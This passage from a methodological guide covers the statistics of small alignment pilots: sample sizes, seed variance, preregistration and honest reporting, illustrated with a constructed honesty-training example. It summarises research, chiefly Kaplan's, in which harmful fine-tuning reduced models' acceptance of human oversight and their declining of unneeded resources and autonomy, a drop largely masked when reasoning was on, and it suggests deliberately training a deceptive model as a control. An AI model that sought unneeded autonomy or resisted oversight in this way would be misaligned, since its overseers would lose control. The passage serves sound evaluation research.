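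A pilot can also give a first estimate of the correlation between the two models' results. At a correlation of 0.3, a paired comparison needs only about 205 prompts, each given to both models, instead of 290 per arm. If the prompts come in groups of paraphrases, the team has to multiply the sample size by the design effect, so a design effect of 3 would raise 290 prompts per arm to 870.

For a training method, the team also has to allow for the variation between training seeds. To have 80% power for a 10-point drop, the standard error must be no more than about 3.6 points. If seeds differ by 5 points, the illustrative figure used earlier, one run can't reach that with any number of prompts. The requirements are roughly:

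| Training runs with the intervention | Prompts per arm to detect a 10-point drop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible |
| 2 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 840 |
| 5 | 480 |
| 10 | 360 |

These figures assume the variation between seeds is known. A team that has to estimate it from three runs would need more runs and more prompts. Even so, going from two runs to three helps far more than writing any number of extra prompts, and adding runs beyond five helps little.

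### One preliminary run and its follow-up

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) is an unusually complete example of moving from a first look to a larger study. It measures harm done by fine-tuning, so it provides no direct evidence on whether any beneficial intervention works, but the statistical problems are the same.

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering. Kaplan measured the percentage of replies that an AI classifier judged aligned, and compared each harmful fine-tune with a model fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions to cancel out the effect of fine-tuning itself.

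The preliminary run covered seven dimensions of alignment with 282 prompts. The overall aligned rate barely changed (−2.6 points, interval −8.2 to 2.4), but the rate for *self-interest*, which tests whether the model declines resources and autonomy that its task doesn't require, fell by about 18 points (interval roughly 7 to 30). The rate for acceptance of human oversight fell by about 16 points, a borderline result. Kaplan chose these two dimensions for further study because they had changed most.

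That kind of selection inflates effects, so Kaplan wrote 30 new questions for each dimension, with six paraphrases of each question, and based the results only on those. Self-interest fell by 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. Kaplan notes that some shrinkage was expected. It doesn't prove that selection was responsible, since 12 is well inside the first interval and the questions had changed. A team that relied on the first run would have reported two effects of similar size, but the oversight result shrank far more, from about 16 points to about 3, and Kaplan treats it as only suggestive.

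### Checking the measurement first

Kaplan ran several checks that an alignment team could copy fairly cheaply.

Every model answered every prompt twice. Two samples from an unchanged model have a true difference of zero, so any measured difference is noise. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, the number expected by chance. This is good evidence that the intervals were about the right width. Comparing the samples can't show whether the judge favours one arm, because both samples come from the same model. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when it scores a model before and after a change, but that holds only if the change doesn't affect the biases.

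The fully harmful fine-tune was a positive control, which showed that the test could detect a change that ought to be there. Without such a check, a null result might just mean that the questions were useless. For the example pilot, a team could include a model it has deliberately trained to deceive.

Kaplan repeated three fine-tunes with a different seed. For the fully harmful Qwen, self-interest fell by 12.1 points in one run and 12.4 in the other. For the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by about 31 and 25 points. The pairs agreed within their intervals, but most of the other fine-tunes had only one run.

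The **minimum detectable effect** at 80% power is 2.8 standard errors. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 beyond that for four in five estimates to be significant. With Kaplan's 30 questions, the minimum was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, which gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points in the noisier cases. The example pilot has a standard error of 7.9 points, so its minimum is 2.8 × 7.9, the 22 points mentioned earlier.

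**Equivalence bounds.** When Kaplan found no shift, he used the 90% interval from an equivalence test to report how large a shift he could not rule out. With reasoning on, a Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers differed from the correct-advice model by −1.2 points, with an interval of −2.9 to 0.9, which gave a bound of 2.9 points in either direction. For Llama trained on correct advice, compared with the untouched model, the bound was 8.6 points, so Kaplan could not rule out a 5-point change. He calculated the bounds after the experiments and had not set the 5-point reference beforehand, so they are better read as descriptions of uncertainty than as successful equivalence tests.

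### A precise null result in the wrong setting

Kaplan then switched off Qwen's reasoning and put the same questions to the same fine-tuned models:

| Harmful share of training answers | Change in self-interest score, reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, the model had passed with a bound of about 3 points, and it was 30 points worse with a setting that operators often change to save money. The bound was correct for the configuration Kaplan tested, but a reader could easily have concluded from it that the harmful data had no effect.

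Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change. In a separate experiment with the 75% model, 256 tokens of reasoning cut the shift from about 21 points to 5. This may be because the training examples contained no reasoning and so changed the model's direct answers most. Reasoning also pushed every model towards a perfect score, which left less room for a difference, but this could explain only part of a 30-point gap.

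An honesty intervention could plausibly also have a large effect in one reasoning setting and almost none in the other. We can't tell from this study, since it covers two small models and harm that Kaplan induced on purpose. AI judges also rated its prompts 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. The measurements with reasoning on came from different server sessions, across which the untouched model's score varied by up to about 3 points, as much as the bound itself. Still, adding a second reasoning setting to a pilot takes little work, because it requires no new prompts or training.

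### Rules for stopping, repeating and scaling up

For the example pilot, the team could write down these constructed rules before seeing any results and then apply them in order:

| Pilot result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The original model deceives on under 10% or over 90% of prompts, or a person disagrees with the judge on more than 5 answers in either arm | Repair the test and repeat once, with new prompts |
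| The estimated drop is under 4 points | Stop |
| The estimated drop is 4 points or more | Scale up to 480 new prompts and five training runs |

The actual result, 18 points from a starting rate of 30%, would lead to the larger study if the judge passed its check. The 4-point bar is deliberately low. More than a third of useless interventions would clear it, but a true 10-point improvement would still miss it about one time in five. A team with many ideas and little money should set it higher.

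The limit of one repeat matters because a team that can run a pilot of a useless intervention up to three times, stopping at the first significant result, raises its chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) gives a real example of a limit on repeats. The researchers attempted one experimental condition five times. Before the last attempt, they committed to recording the condition as missing if it failed again. It failed, and they recorded it as missing.

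The team also needs to decide whether to pool the pilot's answers with the follow-up's. Thabane and colleagues allow pooling only if researchers planned it and accounted for its statistical consequences. Suppose the estimated effect is 18 points on the pilot's 50 prompts and 8 points on 290 new prompts in the follow-up. Pooling gives about 9.5 points, but the team ran the follow-up only because the pilot looked good, so 8 points is the fairer estimate.

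Decision rules for the follow-up should cover effect size as well as significance. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) registered a minimum magnitude alongside its tests. One result showed a noticeable effect, but in a rank-based reanalysis the effect was about a tenth as large and fell below the minimum, so the researchers did not count the hypothesis as supported. In the honesty example, the team could adopt the training if the whole 95% interval lies above 10 points, reject it if the whole interval lies below 10, and otherwise use the cheaper honesty prompt.

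Fixing the categories in advance doesn't guarantee they are good. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose measurements, reran its one surviving comparison between two prompts on 120 new test runs. The difference in the quality of the agents' final choices fell from 0.072 to 0.008, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.052. Under the rule set beforehand, this counted as "direction holds, not significant". But if there were no real difference, a replication would land in that category almost half the time. Of 119 pairs, 37 improved and 33 got worse, which looks much more like a failure to replicate.

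### What preregistration adds

Preregistration, or publishing the plan before collecting the data, lets an outsider check that a team set its rules first. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that researchers who run behavioural experiments on AI should adopt it, and proposes a template. Researchers using the template specify exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the judge's instructions and how they treat refusals. They can also register a pilot as a first stage, together with rules for what happens next, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%.

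Horton and colleagues argued the opposite in 2023, saying that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs are the reason to have it. Few psychologists can afford to run a study forty times, but anyone can try forty system prompts and report only one. To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Depending on the version, the models appeared to show strong anchoring, none or the reverse. Vaccaro's argument is stronger, because cheap reruns let a sceptic check a result only if the sceptic knows what else the researchers tried.

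A team can also try many setups first and then register the one that worked, which is a harder problem. Vaccaro's template therefore includes questions about how many prompts and models the researchers tried in development, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. A dishonest team can lie in its answers, but lying in a public record is riskier than leaving the information out. Some studies add technical safeguards. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening*, the software would not run any condition unless the protocol exactly matched the committed version. *Visible but Not Avoided* relied on its own timestamped files and a log of every call instead of an external registry, which is weaker because readers have to trust the researchers' records.

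Plans also change for good reasons. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models act on their own moral judgements, kept a list of dated amendments, each marked to show whether anyone had seen the data by then. When the researchers changed a choice after seeing results, they reported the conclusion under both versions. That seems a sensible compromise for a pilot, where something nearly always needs changing. Preregistration has modest drawbacks. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that researchers generally recommend it but find that it can lengthen projects and add stress. At the time, AI research venues did not require it.

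Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, go further and have researchers commit to running the final test on a model that doesn't exist yet. They register the whole procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, then use the first qualifying model released. In the study's test period, the median wait would have been about 10 days. Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with no real effect, where certain prompts and settings had produced a false one. The false effect did not carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other.

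Those rates partly reflect chance. On the second task, the true rate was 50%, and a false effect meant scoring at least 53% on 100 items. Chance alone would produce such a score about 31% of the time, so about 69% of false effects would fail to recur even if the models were identical. The observed figure was 73%. The protocol still stops the false finding, but the experiment gives little evidence that manipulation itself fails to transfer between models.

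An alignment team could easily use the protocol for a system prompt. Using it for fine-tuning is harder, because the next model's weights may not be available. If an honesty intervention fails on the new model, the team won't know whether the first result was false or the intervention works only on the old model. Testing new prompts on the original model as well would help distinguish these explanations.

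## How should preliminary alignment findings be reported?

Most people who use a pilot's result never see its data. They read a title, an abstract or one sentence on a slide, then decide whether to copy the intervention, fund a follow-up or ignore it. AI papers often leave out the statistics these readers need to make that decision.

### Current practice

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced new tests for language models. They filtered 46,114 articles from six leading conferences by keyword and with an AI screen, and 29 experts then reviewed the papers that met the criteria. Only 16% of the reviewed papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

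The papers date from 2024 or earlier, and only 8% of the tests concerned alignment. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement between the two was only moderate, so the 16% is approximate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the missing analysis doesn't make every reported difference noise. A 40-point gap on 1,000 independent questions is far too large to be sampling error, even if no one calculated an interval.

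The description of the figure has also changed slightly as people repeat it. Later in their paper, Bean and colleagues write that 16% did "any statistical testing", which leaves out papers that only gave uncertainty estimates. Arawjo writes that 16% report "any statistics", which is broader than the original. These changes are harmless here, but the same kind of rewording turns "15 of 50 against 6 of 50" into "cuts deception by 60%".

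### What the guidance asks for

Authors who submit to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, fill in a checklist that includes whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. They can answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the amount of computing required. Under the checklist's instructions, authors should explain what variation the error bars cover and avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, which are a real risk in small pilots. If the fine-tuned model had deceived on 1 of 50 prompts, the simple interval would run from about −2% to 6%, and the Wilson interval from 0.4% to 10.5%. The instructions also list the bootstrap as a possible method, but it has been unreliable in simulations at this sample size.

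The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. According to Arawjo, the draft asks for confidence intervals but doesn't recommend methods for small samples or AI judges. A separate NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, does offer methods, but NIST demonstrates them on 22 models and three popular benchmarks. Arawjo notes that the research behind this publication covers only pass-or-fail data and acknowledges that very small benchmarks limit what any frequentist method can do.

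In *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026), the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes that almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. The institute doesn't name its method, but the figures match the Wilson interval. The institute describes the interval as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the evaluation with similar questions. That is slightly wrong, because the repeat would have its own sampling error, and its score would fall inside the first interval only about five times in six.

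Two models' intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is statistically significant. The institute's further suggestion, that overlap may leave no statistical reason to think one model is better, can therefore mislead readers of a small pilot. In the example pilot, the Wilson intervals are 19% to 44% without the training and 6% to 24% with it. They overlap, but the interval for the difference, 2 to 33 points, excludes zero. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the p-value for the difference falls to about 0.006, so requiring a gap between them is far stricter than using a threshold of 0.05. Chen and colleagues' capability check required such a gap, which is partly why a method could pass despite a drop of 11 to 13 points. Testing the difference directly would have lowered that limit to about 8 or 9 points.

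The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) does not cover the interpretation of results or *propensity evaluations*, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The example pilot is a propensity evaluation, but two of the network's recommendations are still useful for it: checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and recording each change to the procedure, the reason for it and how it affected the results.

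### What a pilot report needs

The guidance was mostly written for larger tests, so a team has to put together its own list for a small alignment pilot. Filled in for the constructed example, it could look like this:

| Item | Example pilot |
|---|---|
| Raw counts | 15 of 50 deceptive without the training, 6 of 50 with it; 11 prompts improved and 2 worsened |
| Difference and interval | 18 points, 95% interval 2 to 33 |
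| Test | Fisher's exact test, p = 0.048 |
| Sample | 50 unrelated prompts, one answer each; one model; one training run |
| Scoring | AI judge, labels not yet checked by a person |
| Outcomes and variants tried | Deception only; one training recipe |
| Fixed beforehand | The prompts, the outcome and the 0.05 threshold |
| Effect on capability | Not measured |
| Minimum detectable effect | About 22 points at 80% power |

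Raw counts let readers check the arithmetic, try another test or combine the pilot with other studies. Anthropic recommends reporting the difference, its standard error, the confidence interval and the correlation when comparing models. For a pilot that scores each answer as deceptive or not, readers can calculate all of these from the four counts in the first row. If a pilot has only a handful of prompts, the counts may be all that's worth reporting. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. This is a sensible default, though an exact test is still valid below that number and can detect a very large effect.

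Besides the difference and its interval, researchers have to report which test they used, because the methods discussed earlier give p-values from 0.013 to 0.048 for the same answers.

Chandrahas offers a one-line format that covers these items. In his example, model A beats model B by 3.1 points, with an interval of 1.2 to 5.0 and a p-value of 0.002 from a paired test on 1,319 questions. This is enough to compare two finished models on a public benchmark, but a report on an alignment pilot also needs the failure rates, the number of training runs and the scorer.

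A report should list the numbers of prompts, training runs and models separately because each limits a different conclusion. "We tested 500 answers" could mean 500 prompts or 50 prompts with ten answers each. The exact model version and settings matter too, since Kaplan's results depended heavily on the reasoning setting.

The Canadian institute wants evaluators who use an AI judge to report its model version, its instructions and the extent of any human checks. A pilot report should also give the judge's error rates separately for each arm, because a single agreement score can hide a bias towards one arm. The report should define the outcome too. Bean and colleagues found that 48% of the definitions in their review were contested, and they name "harmlessness" as an example from alignment. "Deception" is no clearer, so the team could include two or three borderline answers and show how the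 judge marked them.

Unless a team lists everything it tried, readers can't tell how much the selected results are due to luck. Chandrahas illustrates this with nine models' published scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 comparisons, so he used *Holm's correction*, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. Without it, the simple approximation gives each of those three gaps a p-value of 0.02 to 0.03.

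If the example pilot had measured five outcomes, and the 0.048 for deception was the smallest p-value, Holm's correction would raise it to 0.24. The team could justify leaving the p-value uncorrected if they had named deception as their main outcome beforehand, which is one reason to report what they planned.

The capability entry is needed because a model can avoid deceiving anyone by answering every difficult question with "I can't help with that." Even if the team can't run a full set of capability tests, it should report at least how many answers in each arm were refusals.

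The minimum detectable effect shows what a nonsignificant pilot could have missed. Readers can also use it to judge a significant estimate, because one that falls below it, such as the example pilot's 18 points, is probably inflated. The team should calculate the minimum from the sample size and the expected failure rate. Calculating power from the observed effect instead, as some write-ups do, only restates the p-value, since a result with a p-value near 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%.

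The Canadian institute also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the model's developer. In many pilots, the people who devised the intervention also write the prompts and choose the judge. This is normal for a preliminary study, but evaluators should disclose it.

Guidance differs on whether to publish all the prompts. In Vaccaro's preregistration template, researchers supply the full text of each one, while the institute recommends holding some back because published test items can end up in later models' training data. For a 50-prompt pilot, publishing seems better, provided the follow-up uses new prompts, because readers can then judge what "pressure" meant and the team loses little. The exception is prompts that help people misuse a model, which the institute would share only with developers or trusted bodies.

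### Rewriting the summary

The example pilot's team might first summarise its result like this:

> Honesty training significantly reduces deception by 60%.

A better version is longer:

> In a pilot with one model and one training run, an AI judge marked 15 of 50 answers as deceptive before honesty training and 6 of 50 after it, on the same prompts. The difference is 18 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 33), but the true effect may well be smaller. We have not yet checked the judge's labels or tested whether the model became less helpful. We plan to do both in a study with 480 new prompts and five training runs.

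The revised summary omits "significantly" because most readers take it to mean "a lot", especially next to a large percentage. The p-value can go in the body of the report, since readers of the summary can already see that the interval excludes zero.

The revised wording gives counts because "60%" could describe a fall from 5 deceptive answers to 2 or from 1,500 to 600. It also replaces "deception" with "an AI judge marked … as deceptive", which is what the team observed, so readers who doubt the judge know what to ask about.

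"Honesty training reduces" is a claim about the method in any model at any time. The new version uses the past tense and limits the result to one model and one run. It also compares the two arms directly, so readers can see that the 6 is an improvement on 15.

The summary needs the sentence about uncertainty as well as the interval, because many readers look only at the middle of an interval. Selection on significance makes the true effect more likely to be below 18 points than above, and the summary has to say so, because "uncertain" alone could suggest that the two are equally likely. The plan for the next study shows which doubts the team considers most important, and makes it easier for others to notice if the study never appears.

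A slide or social media post may have room for only one sentence, such as, "In a 50-prompt pilot on one model, answers marked deceptive fell from 15 to 6, but the true drop could be from 2 to 33 percentage points." This leaves out a lot, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for a finding about honesty training in general.

### Matching the verb to the evidence

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
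| The counts alone | "Deceptive answers fell from 15 to 6 of 50." |
| One small pilot whose interval excludes zero | "This suggests that the training makes this model less deceptive." |
| A confirmatory study of one model, with several training runs and checked labels | "The training reduced deception in this test." |
| Consistent results across several models and kinds of prompt | "Honesty training reduces deception in models like these." |

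Writing that the training "reduced" a rate, rather than that the rate "fell", claims that the training caused the change. Someone who gave the training a 50% chance of working before the pilot should typically raise that to about 65% afterwards. That is too low to state the cause as a fact, even with the qualifier "in this test". "Suggests" is better because it shows that the explanation is inferred from the data and may be wrong.

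Authors who worry about overstatement often hedge too much and write something like "Honesty training may potentially help to mitigate deceptive tendencies in some contexts." This sentence would be just as true if the counts had been 15 and 14, or if the team had never run the pilot. It is too vague to be wrong, so it doesn't help a reader decide whether to fund a follow-up. The reader also can't tell from it whether the effect was 2 points or 33, which is the main thing they need to know.

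It helps to check whether a sentence reporting a result would have to change if the result had been different. "The interval runs from 2 to 33 points" passes this test, but "may help in some contexts" would fit almost any result. Each hedge should also state its cause. "We trained the model only once" identifies a problem that more training runs could address, whereas "more research is needed" doesn't specify what is missing.

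### Titles, abstracts and charts

A title has no room for an interval, but it can limit the claim. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* does this well, since "can" limits the claim to what is possible and "well-characterized" excludes failures that are not yet well understood. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* is less careful because it reads like a general law, though the study tested only reading comprehension. For the example pilot, "A pilot of honesty fine-tuning in one chat model" would be a plain and accurate title.

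The abstract should give the numbers of prompts, models and training runs along with the difference and its interval. It should also emphasize the result closest to real use. The abstract by Tice and colleagues gives the fall from 45% to 9%, but a developer would learn more from the smaller fall after post-training. An abstract must also be accurate about which parts of a study the researchers planned, and Fukui's was not.

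The choice of error bars can make the same data look decisive or doubtful. Suppose the team draws two bars at 30% and 12%. Error bars showing one standard error run from about 23% to 37% and from 7% to 17%, and don't overlap. Error bars showing 95% intervals do overlap. The caption should always name the type of error bar, because readers otherwise have to guess. Arawjo prefers confidence intervals, because standard errors encourage overconfidence.

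A better chart for a pilot shows the difference itself, as one point at 18 with a line from 2 to 33. The team can mark zero and its smallest effect of interest on the same axis. With the 10-point threshold used earlier, a reader would see that the line lies above zero but crosses 10.

Arawjo also recommends *gradient plots*, in which the shading fades as values become less compatible with the data. A solid bar, by contrast, can suggest that every value inside it is equally plausible and every value outside it is impossible. He cites research showing that people draw better-calibrated conclusions from gradient plots than from bar charts with error bars. But he did not test his own software on users, and he leaves open whether people would still ignore the uncertainty when they make decisions.

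### Null results

Suppose the example pilot had instead found 15 deceptive answers without the training and 12 with it. The interval for the 6-point reduction would run from about −11 to 23 points, so it would be wrong to report that "honesty training had no effect." A fair summary would be: "We found no clear change. The pilot could not rule out a reduction of up to 23 points or an increase of up to 11."

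Even specialists can easily overstate a null result. Arawjo's model write-up of a null finding, based on the student essays that six AI judges had scored, gives the judges' agreement with people, the number of human labels and a corrected p-value of 0.31. It first says that the test "found no significant difference" and then that follow-up tests "found no difference", which is a stronger claim. It also gives no interval, so a reader can't tell whether the data rule out a large difference. The write-up is a good model for reporting a judge correction, but it needs an interval to be a good model for reporting a null result.

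Publishing null results with their raw counts also corrects the overestimate that comes from publishing only significant ones. In another constructed case, five teams run the same pilot with different prompts, and each finds 15 deceptive answers out of 50 without the training. With the training, they find 6, 11, 12, 14 and 17 out of 50, and only the first team's result is significant. If only that team publishes, readers see an 18-point drop. If all five publish, readers can add the counts and get 75 of 250 without the training and 60 of 250 with it, a drop of 6 points with an interval from about −2 to 14.

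None of the four null results needs a full paper. A paragraph or a row in a shared table would do, as long as it gives the model, the recipe, the counts and any known fault in the test. The fault matters because a failed pilot provides no evidence about the training if the judge couldn't read the answers. OpenAI's follow-up on midtraining is a more detailed early report of mixed results.

One argument against publishing null results for safeguards is that they can show attackers where a system is weak. This hardly applies to honesty training, but it can apply to jailbreak defences. In such cases, the Canadian institute's approach of giving developers the details and the public a general description seems reasonable.

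### Speed and rigour

The main objection to strict reporting is that alignment work is urgent. Developers replace models often, so a careful report can arrive after the model it describes has been retired. If honesty training works, every week of delay allows deceptive answers that the training would have prevented. A long list of requirements might also discourage small teams from writing up quick results, especially null ones.

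Most of that delay would come from gathering more evidence. The team already has nearly every entry in the table of items and can replace the first summary with the second in minutes. Having a person read all 100 answers might take three hours and cost $450 at the hourly rate used earlier. The 480 new prompts for the follow-up would cost about $36,000 at $75 each, before any training. A lab can therefore require the accurate summary without making anyone wait for the larger study.

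A checklist also doesn't have to block publication. Bean and colleagues don't expect every study to satisfy every item on theirs, but they ask authors to explain the ones they skip. The Canadian institute wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk. For a pilot, "not measured" is an acceptable entry and much better than leaving the item out.

It is harder to decide whether to adopt an intervention before the follow-up is finished. In a hypothetical example, the training has a 65% chance of working. It brings a net benefit of 100 units a week if it works and a net loss of 40 if it doesn't, because some answers become evasive for no gain. The follow-up takes six weeks.

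Adopting the training immediately has an expected benefit of 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 40 = 51 units a week, or about 306 over the six weeks. So moving fast is right in this case, as long as the team can easily remove the training later. The team would still need the follow-up, because without it a useless intervention could stay in place for the other 46 weeks of the year, an expected loss of 0.35 × 40 × 46, or about 640 units.

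The figure of 40 may be far too low for a safety measure. A team that believes it has fixed deception may relax its monitoring or stop work on a better method. If this false reassurance raises the loss from a useless intervention to 200 units a week, adopting the intervention immediately loses an average of about 5 units a week, and waiting is slightly better.

The report's wording can decide what the team does. A manager who reads "significantly reduces deception by 60%" may assume, as many people do, that the training is 95% certain to work. With the same costs, adopting the training at once would then seem to gain 85 units a week.
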